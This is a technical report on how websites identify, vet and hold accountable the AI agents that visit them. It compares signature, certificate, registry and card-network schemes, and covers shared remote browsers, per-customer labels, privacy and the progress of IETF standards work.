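Cloudflare's main reply is that, as Laxman writes, "it is ultimately up to the individual site owner" which traffic to allow, and the controls are consistent with this. Cloudflare has also made the program easier to enter than the one its critics described, with no stated traffic minimum, faster checks and a record of each application. In response to the larger complaint, it points to the proposed registries of key directories, which it hopes will support "an open ecosystem of curators" in which its own list would be one of several.

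The reply about owners is formally correct but weaker than it sounds, because an owner who never opens the settings page leaves the decision to Cloudflare. The registries would be a better answer if they were in use, although they only list where to find keys and don't provide the observation and enforcement behind Cloudflare's list. Owners who don't want to rely on Cloudflare's judgement can ask Cloudflare Support to switch off its signature checks and verify the signatures themselves. They then have to decide which signers to admit and monitor those signers' behaviour, which most owners pay a CDN to do.

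## What do agent certificates and registration schemes add to a signature?

A site owner who doesn't want to vet signers or have a CDN do it can rely on an outside issuer that checks operators in advance. The issuer usually records the result in a certificate, a short signed statement that ties a public key to a name for a fixed period.

Suppose `shopbot.example` sends a shop its certificate along with a signed request. The shop checks the certificate with the issuer's public key, which it already has, then checks the agent's signature with the key inside the certificate. The issuer vouches for the operator's key, rather than the operator vouching for it as in a key directory, so the certificate is about as reliable as the issuer's checks.

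### What each check costs an impostor

The cheapest check confirms that the applicant controls a domain. The issuer gives the applicant a random value and asks it to publish the value in the domain's DNS records or at a set address on its website. Software can do this in minutes through a standard called ACME, often for free, so an impostor needs only a $10 domain. The check adds very little to a key directory, because a verifier fetches the directory over an encrypted connection that already depends on this kind of certificate. The copier from the earlier examples could get such a certificate for `googlebot-search.example`.

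The issuer checks an organisation by looking it up in a company register and contacting it through details found independently. A shop can then block the company instead of the domain. The copier's firm needed 20 domains, about $200, to copy a shop's whole catalogue. If each new identity also needs a company, and forming one costs $100, the total is $2,200. That may still be cheap for a valuable catalogue, but forming 20 companies takes time and leaves records of directors and addresses. The shop can also sue the company, although a shell company may be unable to pay damages.

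An issuer typically checks a person by comparing a passport with a live picture of the applicant's face. Nobody can create new faces at will, so an impostor has to steal an identity or pay someone to lend theirs. This check suits an agent that one individual runs, but it suits a company's crawler less well because the person who passes may be an employee with no say over what the crawler does.

### Certificates in the connection itself

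On encrypted web connections, normally only the site presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client, here the agent, presents one too. During connection setup, the agent sends its certificate and signs a record of the exchange so far, which includes fresh random values from both sides. The site checks that signature once and can then attribute every later request on the connection to the same client.

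At the working group's November 2025 meeting, Brian Campbell suggested mutual TLS as a better and more efficient approach, according to the IETF minutes. The minutes don't give Campbell's reasons, but with mutual TLS, an agent that fetches 1,000 pages over one connection signs once instead of 1,000 times and avoids sending about 450 kilobytes of signature headers. A captured signature is useless on any other connection because each connection uses different random values, so the site doesn't need a record of nonces. Most of the saving disappears if the agent reads one page at each of 1,000 sites.

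Mutual TLS also works poorly with CDNs. The agent's connection ends at the CDN, so the site behind it has to rely on the CDN to identify the agent, whereas a CDN can forward a signed request intact. With mutual TLS, the agent signs only the connection setup, so the site's logs can't prove to an outsider which pages the agent requested. Human visitors may also notice the change, since some browsers respond to a certificate request by asking the user to choose one.

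Operators would probably have to get agent certificates from private issuers, because Google has been using its Chrome browser to press public certificate authorities to stop issuing certificates that identify clients. Each site would then have to decide which private issuers to trust.

Visa's program for shopping agents sensibly uses certificates and signatures for different connections. An operator needs a client certificate to connect to Visa's servers, where it already has an account. Its agent signs individual requests to shops, which may not know the operator.

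### The Agent Name Service

Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, propose a fuller system of certificates for AI agents. Courtney works for GoDaddy, which sells domain names and already runs a version of the service. The paper starts with the example of a company's payment agent that is instructed to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent and has to work out whether that agent really belongs to the supplier.

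An operator registers an agent in these steps:

1. It submits the agent's domain, a version number, at least one address where others can reach the agent, and a request for a certificate.
2. A registration authority, currently GoDaddy, checks control of the domain through ACME.
3. The authority obtains an ordinary certificate for the domain, unless the operator already has one, and a second certificate for the agent's full name, such as `ans://v1.5.0.support.example.com`.
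4. It enters the registration in a public log.
5. The operator publishes DNS records that lead to the log entry.

The rules for public certificate authorities forbid names that begin with `ans://`, so the second certificate has to come from a private authority. Anyone who wants to check it must first install that authority's key.

The log is the most useful addition. It uses a Merkle tree. The log's software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. The software signs the root, and nobody can remove or change an old entry without changing the root. To prove that an entry is in the log, the software supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier uses these to recompute the root. A log with n entries has about log₂ n levels, so a proof from a log of a billion entries needs about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each,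 or 960 bytes.

If an operator signed its web requests with the key in its ANS certificate, the log would contain a dated record of that key. A shop in a dispute could then use the log instead of finding an old copy of the operator's key directory. Courtney and colleagues' system doesn't support this, because its agents identify themselves through mutual TLS and don't sign each request.

ANS also checks whether a domain has changed hands. The registration authority repeats the domain check at each renewal and new version, and a monitoring service watches the registrar's record of the owner. If control has changed, the authority must revoke the old registration. This should stop a new owner from inheriting the old owner's standing, although the monitor may miss a sale when the registrar hides its customers' names.

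An operator can also request revocation, for example after its key is stolen. Courtney and colleagues want the private authority's revocation lists to show the change within five minutes. A key directory with a five-minute cache is about as fast. In both cases, how long a thief can use the key depends on how often the verifier checks for changes.

### A fake supplier with a genuine certificate

ANS would not necessarily solve the problem of the $50,000 payment. Courtney and colleagues suppose that an attacker has registered a look-alike domain and obtained an ordinary certificate for it. The attacker could also register the domain with ANS, since the minimum registration requires nothing that the attacker lacks. The payment agent could then run every check in the system and still accept the fake at "Gold", the highest level, which combines the ordinary certificate, a fingerprint of it in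 DNS and the log entry.

The payment agent can catch the fake only if it already has the supplier's real domain or requires a check of the organisation. ANS makes that check optional. An operator can add a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for companies, but these codes are public, so an attacker could enter the supplier's. Courtney and colleagues mention a separate organisation check "when applicable" but don't describe it.

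The version numbers have a similar weakness. Courtney and colleagues require a new version and certificate for every change to the software, to guard against a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly replaces its AI model. But the registration authority doesn't see the software, so a supplier that swaps the model without telling anyone keeps its old certificate, which still lists the audited version. Courtney and colleagues leave proof of which software is running to future work.

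Courtney and colleagues limit the authority's job to identity, so it doesn't judge whether an agent behaves well. Audit firms and reputation services would supply evidence about conduct. When several independent monitors report that an agent's DNS records or description no longer match the log, the authority can confirm the mismatch and publish a notice. Search services that follow the log then drop the agent. A crawler would not trigger this process by ignoring robots.txt.

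GoDaddy opened its registration interface to outside developers in November 2025 (GoDaddy, 2025). According to its developer documentation, the domain check is automatic for domains registered with the company. This could leave one firm selling the name, checking the applicant and keeping the log. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that an authority and a log operator working together could forge records. They propose copying the log's root hash to an outside ledger and letting several authorities compete. Their proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, and the April 2026 revision was set to expire on 15 October.

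### Which machine inside the company?

If an operator runs an agent on hundreds of machines that all share one signing key, its own staff can't tell from a signed order which machine sent it.

SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, gives each program its own name, such as `spiffe://shopbot.example/checkout`. The operator runs its own certificate issuer. Before issuing a certificate, the issuer checks facts such as which machine the program runs on and which account started it. Certificates often last an hour or less and renew automatically, so a stolen one soon stops working even if nobody notices the theft.

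This greatly improves an operator's internal records, but it is little help to an outside shop. No central body assigns the names, so anyone can set up an issuer and call it `shopbot.example`. The shop has to get the issuer's public key from the operator through a channel it trusts before it can rely on the certificates.

The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) is extending the idea to programs that call one another across systems. In one of its designs, an issuer signs a token containing the program's public key, and the program signs each request with the matching private key. Like Web Bot Auth, this design uses RFC 9421 to sign requests, but the verifier gets the public key from the issuer's token instead of the operator's directory.

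An operator could sensibly use both kinds of identity. Its machines would use workload certificates to authenticate to an internal signing service, which would hold the Web Bot Auth key and record which machine requested each signature. If a shop complained about a request, the operator could trace it to a machine. The operator would also have fewer copies of the key to protect.

### "Know Your Agent"

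Banks have to identify their customers under "know your customer" rules, and several companies now sell similar "Know Your Agent" checks. Skyfire, a payments start-up, issues signed tokens that describe an agent and the party behind it. The agent presents the token to a seller, which checks it with Skyfire's public key. As with any certificate, the seller needs to know how Skyfire established the facts. The seller also needs the token to work only with a key the agent holds, or anyone who obtained a copy could present it.

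Loosemore uses the same name for something broader and says it is "not a single product you can buy". In that account, a service provider wants to know who runs the agent, which agent is asking, who sent it, what that person allowed, whether the request stays within those limits, and how to stop it. An identity company can vouch for the first few. Only the person who sent the agent can say what they allowed, and whether a particular order stays within those limits depends on the details of that order.

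### Enrolling with a card network

The card networks can demand more than the issuers above because a shopping agent can't easily pay with a customer's card without them. Visa (2025) launched its Trusted Agent Protocol on 14 October 2025. On the same day, Fourez (2025), in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, set out how shops would recognise agents enrolled in Mastercard's rival program, Agent Pay. Both schemes build on Web Bot Auth.

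An operator joining Visa's program needs Visa's approval to move from a test system to certification and then to live payments. Connecting to the test system alone takes about ten business days. When one company enrols another firm's agent, it must give Visa that firm's legal name, website, city, country and contact email. It must also supply either a tax number or the numbers that identify the firm to its acquirer, the institution that handles a merchant's card payments. The copier's firm could provide all this if it registered as a company, but doing so would leave records at a tax office or a bank.

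Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for shops, lists what the networks require of a certified agent. Before buying, the agent must confirm the customer's identity and get explicit authorisation. It must also record exactly what the customer asked for, avoid handling raw card numbers and follow privacy rules. Certification therefore covers how the agent works, which a domain or company check does not.

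The operator also gives the network its public key. According to Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce*, Cloudflare's account of the two schemes, Visa and Mastercard each host a key directory for the agents they have enrolled. In Mastercard's sample request, the `Signature-Agent` header contains `https://agentpay-key-directory.mastercard.com/`. A shop that finds the agent's key there knows that Mastercard listed it, so the listing serves the same purpose as a certificate. Removing the key revokes the listing once verifiers' stored copies expire.

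Because Mastercard's agents share a directory, a verifier could treat them all as one and block them all for one agent's abuse. The same problem arises with a shared directory at a hosting service. Shops therefore need to tell the agents apart by key.

### What the agent signs for a shop

Visa's and Mastercard's schemes replace the usual `web-bot-auth` tag with their own. Visa's agents use `agent-browser-auth` while browsing and `agent-payer-auth` at checkout, so a thief can't use a captured browsing signature to pay. Mastercard uses `Agent-pay-auth` for both. Each signature covers the site's name and the path, and must include a nonce. Mastercard tells shops to reject any signature valid for more than eight minutes and any nonce they have already seen.

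Mastercard's examples don't follow its own rules. The sample request is valid for an hour, so a shop that applied the eight-minute limit would reject it. The sample program accepts only Visa's two tags and would reject every Agent Pay request. The sample signature also leaves out the `Signature-Agent` entry, which Meunier and Major require agents to sign. A verifier that strictly follows the Web Bot Auth draft would reject these signatures, so a shop or its CDN needs separate rules for them.

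Lohe and Allen list a nonce check among the steps Cloudflare runs on payment-agent requests, though Cloudflare doesn't check nonces for signed bots in general. Cloudflare may make an exception for the payment schemes, but a shop that relies on the check should confirm that somebody is doing it.

An agent can also send the shop signed information about its customer. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce* describes how this works in both schemes. The request contains an identity object, which includes a token that identifies the customer and is signed by Visa or Mastercard. The agent can't forge the token because it doesn't have the network's private key. The agent signs the object with the key it used for the request and includes the same nonce. If a thief moves the object into a different request, the nonces don't match and the shop should reject it. Payment details travel in a similar signed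 container, and Mastercard's *Preparing for Agentic Commerce* tells shops to check its signature, its nonce and a hash of the payment credential.

For the order of shoes from `shopbot.example`, the shop would learn that a card network enrolled the agent and can identify the customer, which is much more than a signature alone establishes. The shop would still have no proof that the customer wanted these shoes, and would have to trust that the certified agent asked the customer and recorded the answer honestly. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) nonetheless promises that merchants can verify that an agent "has the user's permission to act".

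Mastercard and Google are trying to fill this gap with Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard released in March 2026. It links the customer's identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting purchase in one signed record, and each party sees only the parts it needs. If the customer asked for one pair and the agent ordered two, the record should show the difference. The specification is at version 0.1.

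### A certified key and any other key

Mastercard's guide blurs the distinction between enrolled agents and agents that only sign their requests. It tells shops to also accept the generic `web-bot-auth` tag, because ChatGPT's agent uses it. It also says that a verified signature "warrants the highest trust level". The sample program for ChatGPT fetches keys from whatever address is given in the request and reports the request as verified if the signature matches.

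A shop that followed this advice literally would give the copier full access, because any correct signature from `fresh2.example` would pass. The shop should reserve the highest trust for keys in a network's directory and for domains it has chosen itself.

Agents that people run on their own computers with open-source software such as OpenClaw won't have a network's credentials. Mastercard tells shops not to block them for that reason alone, and to apply the fraud checks they use for any online card payment.

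### What a network can take away

An enrolled agent never handles the customer's card number. It asks the network for a payment token, a stand-in number that the network can limit to one shop, one amount or a short time. Mastercard also bars agents from using a card that the customer has already saved with a shop. Visa checks the agent's signature against its registry each time the agent fetches payment credentials, so it could presumably cut off an agent by removing it from the registry. Visa's public guide for operators doesn't say what conduct would lead to removal.

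Losing that access would hurt a company whose business is shopping for people. The loss would apply at every merchant at once, without each shop having to update a block list. But the operator could still browse shops and try to pay with ordinary card details, as an unenrolled agent does. Enrolment offers very little to a crawler that buys nothing, so these schemes don't help a publisher deal with the copier.

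Visa's rules give the sanction some contractual force. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, found that by April 2026 Visa's core rules required identity verification and Visa's own token for agent transactions. Mastercard's public processing rules didn't mention agents at that time, so its requirements rested on the program's documents.

An agent usually can't complete 3-D Secure, the step in which a bank asks the cardholder to confirm an online payment. Mastercard therefore suggests that shops skip the usual challenge for recognised agents, which means relying quite heavily on enrolment. This makes an enrolled agent's signing key more attractive to steal, although the thief would also need a payment token.

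When a purchase goes wrong, the customer can still dispute the charge under the normal card rules. American Express also covers its cardholders for losses from errors by registered agents, according to Mastercard. This is a rare case in which registration brings a promise to pay, though the promise comes from the card company and not the operator. Visa concedes in *Agentic payments from the ground up* that "there's no settled way to unwind a payment that went wrong" when chains of agents pay each other thousands of times an hour.

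### Signed descriptions in Agent2Agent

Agents also send messages to one another, and Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for this in 2025. An agent that accepts work through A2A publishes an Agent Card, a JSON file that describes what it can do, where to reach it and how callers should log in. For example, to reserve two pairs of shoes through a warehouse's agent, `shopbot.example` would first read that agent's card.

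The warehouse can sign the card. Its software first puts the JSON into a standard form, with the field names in a fixed order and no extra spaces, so that the same card always produces the same text, and then signs that text. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the signature identifies the key in a field called `kid` and gives the address of the key set in another called `jku`. If the copier changes the warehouse's address in the card, the signature check fails.

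The copier could instead sign the altered card with a new key and put their own address in `jku`. The signature would then verify, so ShopBot also needs a list of signers it accepts for the warehouse. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that in version 1.0 signing is optional, but clients should check any signature they find. Operators have to decide which signers to trust and what to do when one withdraws a key.

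The signature on the card protects only the description of the warehouse's agent. The order, the reply and all later messages need their own protection. According to Tyk's *A2A security*, the caller obtains credentials separately, such as a password-like API key or an OAuth token, and sends them in the headers of each request. Someone who stole ShopBot's API key could order shoes in its name even if every card involved was genuine.

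The card also describes only the agent that receives the order. The warehouse learns nothing from it about the caller.

Updates on long jobs have the same weakness in the other direction. The warehouse's agent sends them to an address that ShopBot supplied, and Tyk warns that outsiders can forge them if the receiver doesn't authenticate the sender. A forged notice that the shoes have shipped might lead ShopBot to release a payment.

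A2A messages can travel over ordinary web connections, so the agents could sign each one with RFC 9421, including a hash of the content to protect the order. Mutual TLS would protect messages in transit but wouldn't give either side evidence to show anyone else.

### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Who vouches for the key | Facts checked | How a key or agent loses its standing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
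| Mutual TLS | Any issuer the site trusts | Depends on the issuer | Expiry or the issuer's revocation list | Established standard; suggested as an alternative at the IETF |
| Agent Name Service | A registration authority, currently GoDaddy | Domain control; organisation optional | Revocation list and log entry | GoDaddy's service is open; individual IETF draft |
| SPIFFE | The operator itself | Which machine and program | Expiry, often within an hour | In use inside companies; WIMSE is extending the idea |
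| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Legal name, tax or acquirer number, certification | Visa can refuse payment credentials | Open to approved operators |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Mastercard | Customer consent, handling of card data, privacy | Mastercard can remove the key and refuse tokens | Live payments in several markets |
| Signed A2A Agent Card | Whoever signs the card | None required | Left to each client | Optional in version 1.0 |

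## Who is answerable when one agent service acts for many customers?

Suppose a company rents out remote browsers to 5,000 customers and signs every request as `browser.example`. Most customers send agents to compare prices or place orders. The copier's firm, whose own domains the shop has already blocked, opens an account and starts copying the catalogue through the company's browsers. The firm's requests now carry valid signatures from a company the shop trusts.

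The signature doesn't help the shop separate the firm's requests from anyone else's. If the shop blocks `browser.example`, it turns away 4,999 other customers, including some who want to buy shoes. If it does nothing, the firm copies its catalogue. A rate limit isn't much better, because if the shop allows `browser.example` 10,000 pages a day and the firm takes 9,500, all the other customers have to share the remaining 500.

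The browser company could stop just that firm, because it has the firm's account, payment details and session logs. It only needs to know which requests to look up. If it makes a fresh signature for each request, the signature can also serve as a reference number. The shop sends a few signatures from its log, and the company finds the session each one came from. The shop never learns who the customer is. In its July 2025 slides, Google asked for a feedback loop of roughly this kind, so that a site could tell an agent's operator about a bad interaction. Web Bot Auth doesn't have one, so for now the shop has to write to a contact address and may not get a reply.

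Until something better exists, it seems fair for the shop to hold the browser company responsible. The company takes the firm's money, can close the firm's account and, unlike the firm, has a reputation to protect. But a company with 5,000 paying customers may not care much about one small shop unless a CDN takes the shop's side.

### One key for everyone

Remote-browser companies have good reasons to use one key for all their customers. They need only one directory, and customers get some privacy because their traffic looks alike. Anchor, one of the first companies on Cloudflare's signed-agent list, signs its outbound traffic with its own published key.

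Browserbase, another company on that list, has made larger claims for its signature. It wrote that signing would let it "assert the good intentions of our customer's agents", and that a Browserbase identity represents a trustworthy human. Cryptography can't show either. Browserbase could back up both claims by vetting its customers and watching what they do, but then a site is relying on the vetting, and the copier's firm would test how good it is.

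According to The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots*, Cloudflare wants the operators behind a platform's traffic to identify themselves in an existing web header, so that a site can allow OpenAI and have that choice hold through layers of middlemen. This helps with companies that tell the truth, but the copier's firm would presumably leave the header out or put someone else's name in it, unless the browser company checked the name before signing.

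### A key for each customer

The browser company could give each customer a separate key, but if all 5,000 keys are in one directory, a shop that identifies agents by address still treats the customers as one. The shop could block the firm's key alone, but the block would work only until the next key change. The directory would also grow to about 700 kilobytes, which some verifiers might reject as too large.

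Giving each customer a subdomain works better here too, as it does for hosted directories. The shop can block `c4821.browser.example` without blocking the other customers. The company still has to stop the firm from opening a new account and getting a new address. If the company holds the private keys, the signature shows only that the company attributed the request to that customer, and the firm could dispute this.

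Amazon seems to have planned something like this for AgentCore, whose remote browser gained signing in October 2025. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025) promoted signing as a way to avoid CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use to keep bots out. *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth* adds that Amazon was working with Cloudflare and other firewall providers on a "customer-specific key directory format".

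There is no sign that AgentCore has switched to customer keys. AWS's *BrowserSigningConfigInput* documents the signing setting, which in mid-2026 was a single on/off switch with no place for a customer to supply a key. Botcrawl's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser (US East 1)*, an entry in an independent bot directory, identifies the signed browser by Amazon region, not by customer. Neither source rules out customer keys, because Amazon could create a separate key for each customer who turns signing on.

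### Two signatures on one request

A customer's agent can also sign for itself before the remote browser does. Meunier and Major illustrate this with Alice, whose agent uses a remote browser to fetch a page from `origin.example`. The request names two key directories:

```
Signature-Agent: agent="https://agent.alice.example",
                 browser="https://browser.example"
```

The agent signs first and passes the request to the browser, which adds its own signature a second later. They cover different parts:

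| Part of the request | Agent's signature | Browser's signature |
|---|---|---|
| Action, site and path | Yes | Yes |
| Address of the agent's keys | Yes | Yes |
| Address of the browser's keys | No | Yes |
| The agent's finished signature | No | Yes |

The site checks each signature with the key from the matching directory. If both pass, it has evidence that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature.

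A browser that signs the agent's signature must also sign the agent's `Signature-Input` entry and every part of the request listed there, because the entry names those parts but doesn't contain their values. If the browser signed the agent's two entries but not the path, someone could move all the headers to a request for another page, and the browser's signature would still pass. It would seem to show that Alice's agent had asked for that page, although the agent's own signature would fail. If the browser has changed something the agent signed, such as the path, it must not sign the agent's signature and must sign only for itself.

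The site can now apply separate rules to the two parties, such as accepting `browser.example` in general but blocking `agent.alice.example`. The copier's firm could respond by leaving out its agent's signature. To prevent this, the shop would have to require two signatures from every customer of the browser company. The firm would then again have to buy a $10 domain after each block.

Two valid signatures still don't show that Alice's agent authorised the browser, because nothing the agent signed mentions `browser.example`. If the copier got hold of a request signed by Alice's agent, they could open an account with the browser company and send the request through it before the signature expired. The browser would add its own signature and both checks would pass, even if Alice's agent had never dealt with the company. The agent could prevent this by also signing the browser's address, which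 the draft allows. That would show which browser the agent expected to use, but not what Alice had told the agent to do.

Alice would have to sign something herself for that. *Authenticated Delegation for AI Agents*, a position paper, proposes credentials that users issue to their agents, building on OAuth and a related login standard, OpenID Connect. The paper also outlines a way to turn permissions written in ordinary language into auditable access rules. Meunier and Major expect a separate document to cover delegation.

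The two-signature design isn't ready for use either. The example omits the expiry time, which the same draft requires, and its signature values are placeholders. Such a request would also fail at Cloudflare because its `Signature-Agent` entries are labelled.

### A label for each account

The shop can block a firm without knowing who it is, as long as the firm has a label that stays the same from one visit to the next. Google asks for this in its slides. It wants a pseudonymous way to separate the traffic of each customer behind a platform, and says it doesn't want an authoritative user identity. Its stated reason is "Don't penalize everyone for the bad actions of a few."

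The browser company could compute such labels with an HMAC, a hash that mixes in a secret key k:

label = HMAC(k, customer number + site name)

The company would send the label in a header and include it in the signature. The firm gets the same label every time it visits the shop, so the shop can block the firm. At another shop it gets a different label, so the two shops can't match their records by label. The company can identify the customer behind a label by computing the shop's label for each of its 5,000 customers and finding the match, which takes a fraction of a second.

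Meunier and Major let agents sign extra headers but don't define one for this purpose. The shop also has to trust the company not to give the firm a new label after each complaint.

### Cloudflare's 14 problems

In November 2026, Cloudflare made a broader case that sites need to know more about the people behind agents. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) argues that servers now see intermediaries where they used to see users. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that its author, Bryan Becker, lists 14 problems that agents cause for sites, and that sites bear the cost of nearly all of them. They include:

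- **Disputed orders.** An agent buys something and the customer contests the purchase. The shop dealt only with the agent, so it has little evidence of what the customer wanted.
- **Abused passwords.** Someone logs in to another person's account through an agent. The site may see only the remote browser, so it loses clues such as an unfamiliar device.
- **Articles without readers.** An agent fetches an article and passes on the contents. The publisher serves the page, but nobody visits or sees an advertisement.

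These problems arise because tools for stopping fraud, recognising loyal customers and earning money from visits are all designed for people who visit a site directly. VPNs, which relay a person's traffic through another company's servers, have long caused similar trouble, but a site could block them and ask visitors to switch them off. Becker argues that this won't work once most traffic comes from agents. That may be right, but the post gives neither agents' current share of traffic nor a date when they might become the majority.

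Becker proposes an "Intermediation Principle", under which an agent acting between users and sites shouldn't change their business relationship or anyone's security duties. Agents and the companies that run them must be accountable too, because an agent can work around the clock and do many things at once. The security part of the principle is hard to object to, but the business part is more favourable to sites, which are Cloudflare's customers. A reader who sends an agent to fetch an article, partly to avoid the advertisements, may not want to keep that business relationship.

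### The Hashed User ID

Becker's post also describes controls that Cloudflare's customers can use now, including the Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent. Cloudflare launched it on 12 March as part of a fraud-prevention product, so in November the company was applying an existing tool to agents.

Cloudflare computes the ID from the customer's username, which passes through its servers on the way to the shop's site when the customer logs in. The ID is an opaque string. The agent, the browser company and Web Bot Auth play no part in creating it. The ID is different in every zone, Cloudflare's unit of configuration, which is usually one domain. Someone who uses the same email address at two shops therefore has two unrelated IDs.

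According to Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection (Early Access)*, a site can use the ID to find its most active users, look at one user's locations, devices and recent logins, and see whether an attacker is trying leaked passwords on an account. The site can also write a rule that logs, challenges or blocks a particular user. The feature is off by default and open only to Enterprise bot-management customers.

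The November changes connect these accounts to agents. AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026) reports that owners can allow each supported personal agent, block it, or block it only on pages with advertisements. On sites that use the fraud product, login and sign-up records now show any personal agent that sent them, and an overview counts the accounts behind each agent, according to AiSeek. If 300 of a shop's customers use Meta's Muse agent and only one causes trouble, the shop could block that customer and keep the other 299.

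The ID would not have stopped the copying of the catalogue, though, because the copier's firm has no reason to log in, and without a login there is no username to hash. If the shop required a login to view the catalogue, the firm could still create new accounts, each with a new ID. Cloudflare flags sign-ups from disposable email addresses, which makes this harder but not impossible.

Cloudflare's documentation is unclear about who can reverse the ID. It describes the ID as hashed but also says that Cloudflare makes it by "encrypting the primary credentials" of users. Whoever holds the key can decrypt an encrypted username. Nobody can directly reverse a hash, but anyone who knows the method can hash a list of likely usernames and look for a match. If the method contains no secret, hashing a billion leaked email addresses would take about a second at a billion hashes a second. A secret key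 would prevent this, but the documentation doesn't mention one.

Cloudflare and the site can each connect an ID to a person in any case. Cloudflare receives the username at login and can compute the ID from it at every site where the person uses that name. The site can have Cloudflare attach the ID to forwarded requests, then match it to the account logging in. The browser company never sees the ID, so quoting it in a complaint to the company would be useless.

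### The coalition

Becker presents these controls as temporary. Cloudflare wants an open standard that lets agents prove who they are and who they work for, and it has announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take the idea to the IETF. The post's four-level scale of user identity suggests that the coalition won't treat identifying the user as all or nothing.

According to Rijo, the coalition's members are unnamed, which matters because it needs the companies that run agents. Cloudflare can compute an ID for people who log in, but when an agent doesn't log in, only the company running it knows who sent it. Without companies such as Meta and OpenAI, the coalition could specify what information sites want, but it couldn't get anyone to send it.

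It will also have to be developed outside the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group, whose charter covers agents that act for end users but rules out authenticating the users themselves.

### What sites could learn about Alice

Suppose Alice's agent visits a pharmacy, a job site and an airline, and signs as `agent.alice.example` at each. A data broker that buys all three logs can use that address to link her visits, even if Alice clears her cookies. If the agent uses the browser company's shared signature instead, each visit could have come from any of the company's 5,000 customers.

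Flanagan worries about this kind of linking. Observers of an agent may learn what a person was trying to do as well as which pages they opened. In Flanagan's example, someone asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Several airlines' combined logs might reveal much of that. Flanagan points out that a site can recognise software as an agent without learning who is using it, but that the details agents and sites share to build trust could still identify the user.

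Meunier and Major share some of this concern. They warn that a key tied to one person exposes personal information and lets others track that person, and they suggest keys that represent a role, a company or an automated service, such as `news-aggregator-bot`. They also advise against long-lived, globally unique key identifiers unless strictly necessary. The latest revision softened the warning about personal keys by removing the formal requirement words.

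The advice doesn't fit well with the rest of the draft. Changing keys doesn't protect Alice's privacy, because the address stays the same. The address also contains her name, which the privacy section warns about.

The remedies differ a good deal in what they expose. This table considers only the signature or label, leaving aside cookies and other means of tracking:

| What the site sees | Can one site link a customer's visits? | Can two sites link the same customer? |
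|---|---|---|
| The browser company's shared address | No | No |
| An address for each customer or agent | Yes | Yes |
| The browser company's label for each site | Yes | No |
| Hashed User ID | Yes, after login | No, though they could compare usernames |

IETF's *Web bot auth Glossary* (2025) uses the term unlinkability when a verifier can't connect several interactions from the same agent. To block the firm on its next visit, the shop must be able to link that visit to an earlier one. It doesn't need to know about the firm's visits to other shops, so the objection is strong against a single name used at every site but much weaker against a separate label for each site. With separate labels, the firm starts with no record at each new shop, unless the browser company closes its account.

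Some products are moving towards names that work everywhere. Fortune (2026) describes a Cloudflare identity service that gives a user a permanent web address to assign to their agents, so that the agents can tell a merchant who the user is. Users can choose to remain pseudonymous, which hides their names, but merchants could still link a user's purchases if the user's agents gave every merchant the same pseudonym.

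### Delegation and traceability at the IETF

The IETF returned to these questions at its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan describes a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups and an exploratory session called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability, or AUDIT.

In the joint session, participants discussed a confusion in OAuth between a piece of software and one running copy of it. The shop has the same problem with the browser company, because it wants to stop one customer's use of the service but `browser.example` identifies the service as a whole. Subagents complicate this further. If Alice's agent creates a subagent to handle part of a task, a site may need to know about the subagent, the original agent, Alice or none of them. Flanagan doubts that everyone in a transaction needs all of this information.

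Flanagan also separates authority from identity. A shop may need proof that somebody allowed an agent to spend up to $100 on shoes, but not that person's name. The card networks' schemes already handle some of this for payments.

Traceability is harder to reconcile with privacy, because a complete record of who asked whom to do what is also a detailed account of Alice's life. One way to protect her privacy is for each party to record only the party it dealt with directly. The shop records the browser company, the browser company records which agent it served, and the agent's operator records that it was working for Alice. A court could use these records to trace a disputed order back to Alice, while the shop alone could trace it only to the browser company. If any of them deleted its logs, the court could no longer do so.

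## Who signs and who checks so far, and why do others hold back?

Companies were using Web Bot Auth months before the IETF chartered a working group for it. Meunier's early draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (2025), is dated 7 May, and Cloudflare announced the proposal on 15 May. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare began accepting signatures in its verified-bots program on 1 July. OpenAI's agent began signing each request on 25 July, as DataDome reported at the time. An exploratory IETF group met that month, but the IETF didn't charter the working group until 23 October.

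The IETF group missed all three deadlines in its charter. It was supposed to send two specifications to the committee that approves standards by April 2026, one for authenticating bots and one for giving sites more information about them. Operational advice was due in August. Over the winter, the group's document page, IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, listed five related drafts, all by individuals. The group had no document of its own until 1 September 2026, when it adopted Meunier and Major's draft. It still hasn't adopted the registry proposal, which would probably supply the second specification.

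In October 2025, after companies had already built on the format, the `Signature-Agent` header changed from a plain address in quotation marks to a labelled one. Meunier and Major list 11 client programs and three server programs that implement the protocol, but they list eight of the clients and two of the servers under a version from before that change. The other four are Cloudflare's. Some of the ten older programs may have been updated since.

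The September draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Most of the news since September has come from companies. Meta began signing some requests in October, and in November Cloudflare announced its coalition on delegation.

### Who signs

| Agent | Requests that carry a signature | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's Cloud browser | Outbound requests | OpenAI's documentation |
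| Google-Agent | Some | Google's documentation |
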